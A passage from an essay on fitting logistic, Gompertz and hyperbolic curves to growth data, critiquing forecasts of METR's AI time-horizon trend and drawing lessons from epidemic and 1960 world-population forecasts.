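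Mwenebitu and colleagues also backtested the Gompertz curve by refitting it to the data available 22, 17, 11 and 6 days before 14 July and forecasting that day's total. Every forecast was too low, by 27%, 22%, 12% and 6% respectively. The four forecasts share one outcome and much of their data, so they amount to little more than a single test. Still, forecasts would be too low if the fitted curve levelled off too early.

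For January 2027, the logistic curve gave about 2,400 cases and the Gompertz about 3,500. Continuing at the recent pace of 48 cases a day gave 10,800. At that pace, the outbreak would have passed the top of the logistic's 95% interval, 2,722 cases, in two weeks.

S-curves look much better after a wave has ended. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019) fitted the same three S-curves to Zika outbreaks in eight places in Brazil. The Richards curve fitted best in three places, the logistic in three and the Gompertz in two, so no single curve was best even for one virus in one season. But with the full data, the choice of curve hardly mattered. In Bahia, which had the largest outbreak, the three curves gave final sizes of 55,000 to 60,000 cases. When Zhao and colleagues refitted the curves without the latest weeks, the estimated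 size stayed close to the full-data estimate only if the remaining data extended past the turning point.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

The AI version of this problem arose in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had found that sigmoids fitted to METR's horizons put the inflection far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, who had more recent data, fitted a sigmoid to 15 of METR's frontier models and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. They chose the curve that minimized the mean squared error in minutes:

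loss = (1/15) · Σ (hᵢ − ĥ(tᵢ))²

Here hᵢ is METR's horizon for model i, and ĥ(tᵢ) is the height of the curve on that model's release date.

The losses of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is unfair because one curve was fitted in minutes and the other in logarithms, but a typical error of 5 minutes is also suspiciously small. METR's estimate for GPT-5, one of the highest points in the series, was 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281. A curve that passes within minutes of such uncertain estimates is probably fitting their errors as well as the trend.

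A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts its ceiling near 200 minutes. A Gompertz curve with the same inflection point would level off at about 270 minutes.

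METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, on 19 December 2025. A curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes would miss that point by at least 89 minutes, which alone would add more than 500 to the loss. The loss is 27, so the fit can't have included Claude Opus 4.5. By January 2026 METR counted 17 frontier models on its original tasks, two more than Ge and colleagues used. Perhaps Ge and colleagues had collected their data earlier.

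Including Opus 4.5 would have made a large difference. In a rough calculation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, logistics with ceilings of 400 and 1,000 minutes and a plain exponential all fit about equally well, with typical errors of 33 or 34 minutes. The 400-minute logistic has its inflection in October 2025, the 1,000-minute logistic has its inflection in June 2026, and the exponential has none.

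One estimate above the ceiling would not rule out the sigmoid, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks extended as low as 110 minutes. A co-author of the time-horizon paper wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and the lower figure is close to the implied ceiling. The later measurements are harder to reconcile with the sigmoid, but METR made them with different tasks. The revised tasks raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages gives a range of 3 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 10 minutes.

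| Model | Tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Implied ceiling on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | about 3 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | revised | 5 h 20 min | 3 h 42 min to 5 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | revised | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 42 min to 5 h 10 min |
| Best public models, November 2026 | new, harder | up to 27 h | unknown |

METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, the same month as the paper. Barry's alternative analyses lower its horizon to between 7 and 9 hours, still above the ceiling. Only the most extreme reduction he considers possible, 60%, would bring it into the converted range, at 4 hours 48 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours on new tasks. No conversion exists for those tasks, but that figure is more than five times the top of the converted range.

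Errors in METR's method don't explain why later measurements exceeded the predicted ceiling. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but such an error would shift the ceiling and the later measurements together. The growth past 200 minutes also doesn't come from an easy part of the scale, since the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes.

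METR's original exponential was also too low, because it extended an old growth rate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute time horizon in February 2025 and doubling every 207 days gives just under five hours in July 2026, which Opus 4.6 had passed months earlier. The sigmoid had a larger error because its shape implied that growth in the same series had already begun to level off.

Besides fitting a single sigmoid, Ge and colleagues modeled capability as the product of two S-curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning ability, each improving at its own rate. In this model, reasoning drove most of the gains of the previous two years and would soon reach its own inflection point. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

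Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of many S-curves with successive inflections keeps growing until the last factor reaches its inflection, and from then on is within a factor of four of its ceiling. The proof gives no reason to think that reasoning is the last factor. If developers keep adding new factors, as aircraft engineers did, the product keeps growing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will.

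Ge and colleagues presented the sigmoid as an equally plausible alternative and said they were not making a rigorous forecast. The International Conference on Machine Learning version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps the stated aim, "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". The exercise is useful for that aim, because curves that fit METR's data well can imply very different futures. But they also argue in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth and that the inflection point has already passed. Those are claims about the world, and a fit to one half of an S-curve can't support them. If they had followed the advice in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, they would have correctly reported 200 minutes as a lower bound on the ceiling.

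### When a logistic is justified

A logistic is a reasonable choice when the analyst knows the ceiling without having to estimate it from the curve. The easiest case is a score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of questions answered correctly. With the ceiling set at 100%, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise linearly over time, and only the slope and the starting level remain to be estimated. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 20% in a year. An exponential would reach 80% a year later and an impossible 320% the year after. A logistic would reach 50% about 11 months after the 20% score and 90% a little over two years after it.

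The real ceiling may be below a perfect score because some questions have wrong answer keys. An analyst should inspect the questions to estimate what share have wrong keys, since the ceiling can't be read from the curve until scores have nearly stopped rising.

Epidemiologists can sometimes calculate a ceiling from how a disease spreads. If each infected person infects R₀ others in a population with no immunity, infections in a simple model start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ has caught the disease. That is half the population when R₀ is 2 and two thirds when it is 3. Sandberg and colleagues warn that estimates of R₀ are poor early in an outbreak of a new disease, when a forecast would be most useful. Information about timing can also help determine the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues tried setting the turning point of Zika outbreaks to shortly before May, because Brazil's mosquito population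 falls then.

Knowing the growth rate independently helps less in estimating the ceiling than it may seem. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy readings from the rising half of a logistic with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. But individual estimates varied more when they knew the growth rate, and their prior allowed ceilings from 0 to 2, a range centred on the correct answer.

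For AI, the corresponding information concerns the inputs: chips, electricity, training data and money. If an input can still grow R-fold and is growing g-fold a year, it reaches its limit after ln R / ln g years. An input that grows fourfold a year and can grow another thousandfold reaches its limit in about five years. If the thousandfold estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer becomes 3.3 or 6.6 years, so even a crude estimate of the limit gives a useful range of dates. The calculation doesn't depend on how an input converts into hours of work.

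The time horizon reached by then is far less certain. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 3.3 years of growth multiplies the horizon about 2,000-fold and 6.6 years about five million-fold. Growth can also continue after an input reaches its limit. A company that can no longer raise its spending can keep spending at the highest level it reached, and researchers can keep finding better ways to use the same chips. A piecewise curve that switches to a slower trend at the date given by the input calculation therefore usually represents a limit on inputs better than a logistic that flattens out completely.

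## Hyperbolic curves and faster-than-exponential growth

Feedback can raise a quantity's growth rate as the quantity grows, whereas a ceiling lowers it. For example, better tools may let researchers build the next tools sooner. Under the hyperbolic law, the growth rate r·x^ε is multiplied by 2^ε each time x doubles.

### The parameter d

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which represents this effect with a single number, d, the ratio of each doubling's duration to that of the one before. Growth is exponential at d = 1, slower than exponential above 1, and superexponential below 1. For the hyperbolic law, d equals 2^(−ε). Strictly, the model applies d to the growth in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) that each doubling requires, rather than to its duration. The two definitions agree as long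 as effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate.

If the next doubling takes T months, the one after it takes d·T, then d²·T, and so on. Together they take

S = T + d·T + d²·T + …

Multiplying by d gives the same sum without its first term, so S − d·S = T. Therefore

S = T/(1 − d)

when d is below 1. T = 4 and d = 0.9 give the 40 months of the earlier hyperbolic example. At d = 1 or above, the sum has no limit. The first n doublings take T·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months.

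Four months is a current estimate of T. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives present doubling times of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland), down from 5.5. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours, the top of METR's November range, and assumes the next doubling takes four months.

| d | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon | Months to infinity |
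|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 53 | never |
| 0.95 | 10.1 | 39 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 19 | 20 |

The value of d has little effect on the date of the one-month horizon but a large effect on the date of the 125-year horizon. Because its early effect is small, d is also hard to measure. At d = 0.9, the horizon doubles four times in just under 14 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, it would double 3.4 times in the same period and end up about two thirds as long. That difference is smaller than METR's usual error for one model.

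### Arguments for a d below 1

The first argument is that an AI able to do every human task would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend must eventually become superexponential.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any real AI is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 10 years to 10,000 but would still be finite. The reply conceded that exponentials are generally much more common than superexponentials, but defended a superexponential for METR's trend. The error-rate mechanism described earlier supports the reader, because a horizon of 0.69/q steps is infinite only if the error rate q is exactly zero. An AI that checked its own work would make q smaller but not zero.

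For a forecaster, a horizon of 10,000 years is practically the same as an infinite one, so this objection matters less than timing. The definition implies that the curve bends upward somewhere between today's horizon and infinity. The horizon could double at a steady pace until it reached ten years and only then start doubling faster, and measurements on tasks of a few hours would not show this in advance.

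Another argument is that long tasks mostly require the same skills. An AI that can run a one-year project probably needs to learn little more to run a two-year one, but going from ten minutes to twenty may require new abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. Suppose each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last and AIs acquire skills at a constant rate. Then d is 0.9, and an AI that learned ten times as many new skills as the next doubling requires could handle tasks of any length. Any d below 1 similarly implies that a finite number of skills is enough.

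The measurements so far don't show doublings getting easier in this way. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that doublings above 30 minutes are harder for AIs than those just below it. Training on long tasks is also slow, because each attempt takes longer and developers have fewer examples. One of the model's builders says he sets d somewhat higher than he otherwise would because of such bottlenecks.

The third argument is that AI speeds up AI research. Whether this shortens the doublings depends on how fast the research gets harder:

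d = (increase in research needed per doubling) / (increase in research speed per doubling)

Suppose each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If an AI with twice the horizon also makes research 1.3 times as fast, each doubling takes 1.2/1.3, or 0.92, times as long as the last, so d is 0.92 and progress speeds up. If it makes research only 1.1 times as fast, d is 1.09 and progress slows. Experiments need chips as well as programmers, so automating the programming may leave researchers waiting for computing time.

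The AI Futures Project models this loop separately, as faster growth in effective compute, so the horizon in its model can accelerate even at d = 1. A forecaster who lowers d because AI will speed up research and also models the speed-up separately counts its effect twice.

The value of d remains a judgement. It is one of 33 parameters in a model that METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises for depending so heavily on d. The model's builders, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the horizon trend should be, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. To avoid these problems, they now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

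In the simplest version, with Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift is 2 today, uplift minus one doubles every five months, and coding is fully automated at an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If d were 0.9, it would take 18 months. The forecast is far less sensitive to d than in the 125-year column above because fewer doublings remain. But today's uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, and an Anthropic staff survey gave 4.

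### Signs of self-acceleration in late 2026

The best evidence that the research loop has started comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the estimated speed-up depends partly on how the index is scaled.

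METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up, though its evidence for this is confidential.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They concluded that AI would probably automate AI research in 2027. The miss shows that a model with the feedback built in can still be badly wrong about how strong that feedback is. The new forecast also depends on METR's guess.

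Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

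A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two statements are compatible. If each step forward takes 1.2 times as much research as the last and AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, then d is 1, and progress follows a straight line on a log scale even though AI's help is essential. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, and Google's situation may also have changed between the two statements.

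Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Messy real work would produce a gap in level even if both trends had the same shape. Growth rates are more relevant to d, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation. Four months at one company is a short test, but it covers real research tasks, which any feedback has to work through.

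So far, one company has roughly doubled its pace once, which also fits a piecewise trend with a single break. A hyperbola requires the pace to keep rising over the following doublings.

### Hyperbolas fitted to METR's horizons

Later in 2025, after METR added GPT-5 to its series, a post on the forum LessWrong disputed the finding that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola. It fitted the curve

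H = A/(t₁ − t)^q

where H is the horizon, t₁ is the date at which it becomes infinite, and q sets how abruptly it gets there. The hyperbola had a much smaller squared error than an exponential, and the post suggested that a singularity might be near.

Another user read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. It then measured both curves' errors on the raw horizons, which favoured the hyperbola. The table gives the total squared errors from the original comparison and two fairer ones.

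| Fitting method | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential in logs, hyperbola in raw horizons | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| Both in raw horizons | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Both in logs | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The exponential won both fair comparisons, and the first author agreed and corrected the post. The critic also warned against reading much into this result, because a double exponential looked almost identical over the data and had a similar error, while a sigmoid had a lower error. The double exponential and the sigmoid lead to opposite forecasts.

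These fits tested only steep hyperbolas. In this formula d equals 2^(−1/q), so the curve with q = 2 in the first comparison has a d of 0.71. A d of 0.9 corresponds to q = 6.6, which gives a much gentler curve that is far harder to distinguish from an exponential. The result is good evidence against an imminent blow-up but weak evidence against the values of d that AI forecasters use.

The whole series offers another rough check. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes a share 1 − d of the time left until infinity, so the doubling time shrinks by 1 − d months every month. Counting back from METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, d = 0.9 implies fewer than 8 doublings between February 2019 and February 2025, while METR's estimate of 207 days per doubling implies 10.6. A d of 0.94 gives about 10.3, close to METR's figure, and puts infinity in late 2031. But a steady seven-month doubling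 time that shortened in 2024 also matches both METR estimates, and it never reaches infinity. A more careful statistical method can't extract a date from these data either, since the date barely moved from its prior when Moss tried one.

A defender of the hyperbola can instead change what the horizon measures. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does this by measuring AIs against METR's human professionals. Write the log-odds of success on a task of length t as a − b·log₂ t for the AI and a_h − b_h·log₂ t for the humans. The horizon is the length at which the two lines cross:

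log₂ t = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

Here b measures how quickly success falls off with length. If the AI's b declines towards the human value, the denominator shrinks to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity at a finite date. The AI doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen, only as steady as people over long tasks. The post reports a better AIC for a hyperbola than for an exponential on this measure, but agrees that METR's own horizons, at a fixed reliability, are probably exponential.

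The same division by a number near zero makes the measure unstable. For Claude Opus 4.5 it gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, which the author told readers not to over-interpret. METR's professionals may not have had strong incentives to succeed. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. The same assumption moved the estimated date at which AI catches up only from early to late 2026.

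Commenters also doubted that AIs were steadily approaching the human slope. The slope can be tracked by the ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, which is larger when success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. Across twelve OpenAI models, the ratio fluctuated between 3.5 and 6.8, while for Claude Opus 4.5 it was 10.6. The author replied that the trend among OpenAI's models was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the trend across all companies became significant only with Claude Opus 4.5. Because the curve's blow-up depends on one model, the curve is a poor basis for forecasting a date.

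### The 1960 forecast of world population

The best-known hyperbolic forecast has now reached its date. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* on the growth of world population. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and producing what it needs. Growth per person would then rise with population. They fitted this law to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

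N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. The exponent is almost exactly 1, so the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and d is about 0.5. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out, the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 and should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

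The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November. The paper named Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke. The fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, which covered only parameter uncertainty.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

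| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 *Science* article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. The population then fell behind so quickly that by 2023 the formula's figure was almost seven times too high. In 2026, the French demographic institute INED's *All countries* table puts the population at 8.30 billion, growing by 0.83% a year. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

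The growth rate left the curve much earlier than the population did. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the rate peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963, three years after the forecast appeared, and fell below 1% by 2020. The formula required 2% in 1977, 3% in 1994 and about 15% in 2020. Total population stayed on target for 30 years, but an analyst who checked the growth rate could have seen the failure by the late 1970s. For an AI trend, the equivalent check is whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

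In Cohen's explanation, the feedback broke because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had looked for limits in food and technology and found none. To test their fit, they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This test could not have shown that they had missed a limit, because it compared early extrapolations with a later extrapolation rather than with anything that had happened.

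Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite and wanted to show that society would need a way to control its size. Von Foerster's paper does call for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population constant by roughly halving the birth rate. The global birth rate has since roughly halved without one. The population is still growing because the death rate has also fallen, to about 8 a year per 1,000 people, compared with 16 births.

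The date was also less certain than the quality of the fit suggested. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted the curve to modern data and found that the years 1700 to 2000 are described well by a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. Growth before 1700 was much slower, so the law did not hold over the full two thousand years that the 1960 paper covered. The paper also describes an earlier study that assumed infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 and fitted the exponent each time. The fitted exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to a simple hyperbola, so a small change in the exponent can move the date by a decade.

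Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against time, where N is world population, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the date of the infinity, and departures from it are easy to see. The points after 2000 bend away from zero. Replacing the hyperbola still meant choosing a curve without knowing the right model, and Yakovenko chose one with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN estimate has already passed that figure, though Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower.

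### Using a hyperbolic fit

A good hyperbolic fit is a reason to look for a feedback loop. In the population case there was one for about three centuries, and an exponential fitted in 1960 to the long-run average would have missed it. The fit doesn't show how long the feedback will last. That depends on the mechanism, so a forecaster who reports a hyperbola should say what feeds back into what, and what could interrupt it. For AI research, possible interruptions include a shortage of chips for experiments and ideas getting harder to find faster than AI can speed up the search.

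The date when a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity is best treated as the date by which the trend must end. A quantity that can't be infinite must leave the curve before then, and population growth did so 63 years before. The definition of a time horizon allows it to be infinite, but the tasks that measure it run out first, as METR's did at 16 hours. A forecaster can still use the near part of the curve, as long as they compare the next few doublings with an exponential that starts from the same pace. In the table of d values above, switching between the two curves changes the forecast date for a one-month horizon by less than two months.

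## Forecasting near a turning point

A trend is hardest to forecast near a turning point, a date when it changes direction or speed. The best record of what goes wrong at such times comes from epidemic forecasting. US Covid cases rose and fell several times between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, while dozens of teams published forecasts.

### Covid case forecasts in rising and falling waves

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts of US COVID-19 cases that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead. The baseline forecast repeated last week's case count for each of the next four weeks, with an interval based on the past errors of such forecasts. Of 22 teams, 7 beat this baseline at state level and 11 did at national level.

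Most teams were also overconfident. Only one team's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale, and that team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The worst team's intervals contained 23% of outcomes. Coverage was lowest when cases were climbing, and fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In December 2021, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every forecast length, and the CDC stopped posting case forecasts.

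Lopez and colleagues sorted each week in each state into one of four phases: increasing, peak, decreasing or low point. They counted a forecast as predicting an increase if the middle half of its range lay entirely above the latest count, which implies at least a 75% chance of a rise. Most forecasts gave no clear direction. But forecasts of an increase were more common at peaks than in any other phase, including weeks when cases were actually increasing. Forecasts of a decrease were also common at low points, just before cases rose again. Many teams were in effect extending the recent trend past the turn.

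Forecasts that got the direction right often got the speed wrong. Teams generally forecast too few cases when counts were rising and too many when they were falling. The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams in both phases because its intervals were wider. These results hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised or erratic counts, so bad data don't explain them. A likelier explanation is that only 3 of the 26 models they evaluated assumed people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

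### Predicting the date of a peak

Friedman and colleagues tested whether seven international models could predict when daily deaths would peak. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made one week before the peak, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight weeks. At six weeks, the best model was typically off by 15 days and the worst by 34.

These errors can be compared with those of a forecaster who always announces that the peak is today. The "one week" group contains forecasts made 7 to 13 days before the peak, so this forecaster would typically have been about 10 days out, barely worse than the models' 8 days. In the eight-week group, the same rule would have been about 59 days out, and the models halved that error. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat informative well in advance, but a hospital that planned around them could have been a month out.

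The predicted peaks also tended to come too early, by a median of 8 days for a country's or state's first peak and 7 days for later ones. Logistic curves fitted to rising data err in the same direction, since they tend to place the inflection close to the present. The modellers learned little from earlier waves, as the typical error fell only from 19 days for first peaks to 16 for later ones. The test covers only peaks that happened, and some of the researchers worked on one of the seven models, IHME's.

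In a single wave, a forecaster can predict the peak too early and then, after cases keep rising, expect the rise to continue when the peak arrives. Predicting peaks too early is therefore consistent with the finding that forecasts of further increase were most common at peaks. But one study scored deaths and the other cases, with mostly different models, so the findings may differ because of the models.

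### Why a bend does not imply a ceiling

On a logarithmic chart, a curve bends downwards whenever growth slows. It levels off only if growth falls to zero. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, show how little the bend reveals about which will happen. They added lockdown to a standard epidemic model. Uninfected people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, for example because they do essential work or break the rules. At time t after lockdown begins, the share of uninfected people who are not confined is

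s(t) = (p + q · e^(−(p+q)·t)) / (p + q)

and the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth rate = β · s(t) − m

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when nobody is confined, and m is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The share s starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q), so growth slows and the curve bends. Infections peak only if β·p/(p + q) is smaller than m. Otherwise the epidemic keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly, until there are noticeably fewer people left to infect.

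Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. Only 26% of the parameter values consistent with the data led to a peak. In the rest, lockdown slowed the epidemic without stopping it. The actual peak came around 18 April. However, the forecast assumed that existing measures would stay the same, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low.

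A calculation with their formulas shows the difficulty. Both epidemics in the table use values that Castro and colleagues took from the Spanish fit (β = 0.425, q = 0.062 and m = 0.021 per day). The left column also uses their value for p, 0.007, while the right column uses 0.002.

| Days since lockdown began | 10% of people stay unconfined (p = 0.007) | 3% stay unconfined (p = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
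| 0 | doubling every 1.7 days | doubling every 1.7 days |
| 18 | doubling every 5.2 days | doubling every 5.7 days |
| 40 | doubling every 15 days | doubling every 29 days |
| 62 | doubling every 25 days | peak |
| 90 | doubling every 30 days | halving every 108 days |

On day 18, the doubling time has roughly tripled in both epidemics, and their case numbers differ by about 7%. Six weeks later, one will peak while the other is still doubling every month. The long-run share of unconfined people that separates the two outcomes is about 5%, and nobody could have measured it that precisely in March 2020.

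Better data would have helped only partly. Castro and colleagues simulated the left-hand epidemic without reporting errors and fitted the model to its growth phase. The fit gave a 3% chance of a peak, which nearly settled whether growth would stop, but the trajectories compatible with the data still varied widely. Adding more days of data did not always narrow their range. Even after the Spanish peak, estimates of the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

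Logistic and Gompertz curves both have a ceiling by construction, so neither can represent growth that continues without limit. An analyst who fits one to a bending trend has already assumed that growth will stop, and the fit only estimates when and at what level.

A slowdown in the growth of AI time horizons would also look much like a plateau at first. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, the trend would bend visibly on a log chart. The horizon would then take 21 months to grow from 27 hours, the top of METR's November range, to one month of work, compared with 10.5 months at the old pace. If it instead plateaued at 100 hours, it would never reach one month of work.

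### Confirming a turning point afterwards

If turning points are hard to predict, forecasters might still recognise them quickly. Hsieh and Cheng (2006) tested this in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, using Toronto's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, which had about 250 cases in two waves. They fitted a Richards curve, the S-curve with an adjustable shape, to each wave and refitted it as they added later data. They counted a turning point as detectable once the estimates settled or, for the start of a new wave, once settled estimates began to drift.

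| Turning point | Date | Detectable by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave starts to slow | 25 March | 4 April | 10 days |
| Second wave begins | 27 April | 2 May | 5 days |
| Second wave starts to slow | 24 May | 31 May | 7 days |

A curve fitted to data ending on 25 March, the day of the turning point, put the first wave's final size at 60 cases, with a 95% interval of 55 to 65. The actual final size was 144. By 4 April, ten days after the turning point, the estimate was 141, with an interval of 116 to 165.

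These delays would probably be longer in a live outbreak. Hsieh and Cheng used the complete record, sorted by the date symptoms began, whereas health officials learn of each case only later. The five-day detection looks especially weak because the only sign of a second wave on 2 May was that the estimated size of the first had risen from 144.1 to 144.8 cases, a change well within the estimate's uncertainty interval. The estimated date of that turn kept moving, mostly between 23 and 27 April, until the fit included data up to 18 May.

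In the first wave, SARS cases initially doubled about every 4.7 days, so the delays amount to one or two doubling times. For an AI trend that doubles every four months, the equivalent delay would be four to eight months. AI forecasters also have far fewer measurements.

### How long an AI slowdown would stay hidden

Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon lengthens from four months to eight. After another t months, the old trend would have produced t/4 doublings and the new one t/8, so the time horizon is t/8 doublings below the old trend.

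| Months since the slowdown | Doublings expected | Doublings achieved | Shortfall | Expected horizon ÷ actual horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

METR's 95% intervals for single models extend about one doubling in each direction. A model released four months after the slowdown would fall half a doubling short of the earlier trend, well within this range. The shortfall would reach the edge of the interval after eight months.

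An analyst can detect a slowdown earlier with several models than with one. Suppose a frontier model appears every two months, each with an independent error of that size, and the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the slowdown exactly. A test at the 5% level would then detect the slowdown about 45% of the time after six months, 77% after eight and 95% after ten. In practice the analyst knows neither exactly, so detection would take longer. But METR's errors are partly shared between models, which would make a change in slope easier to see.

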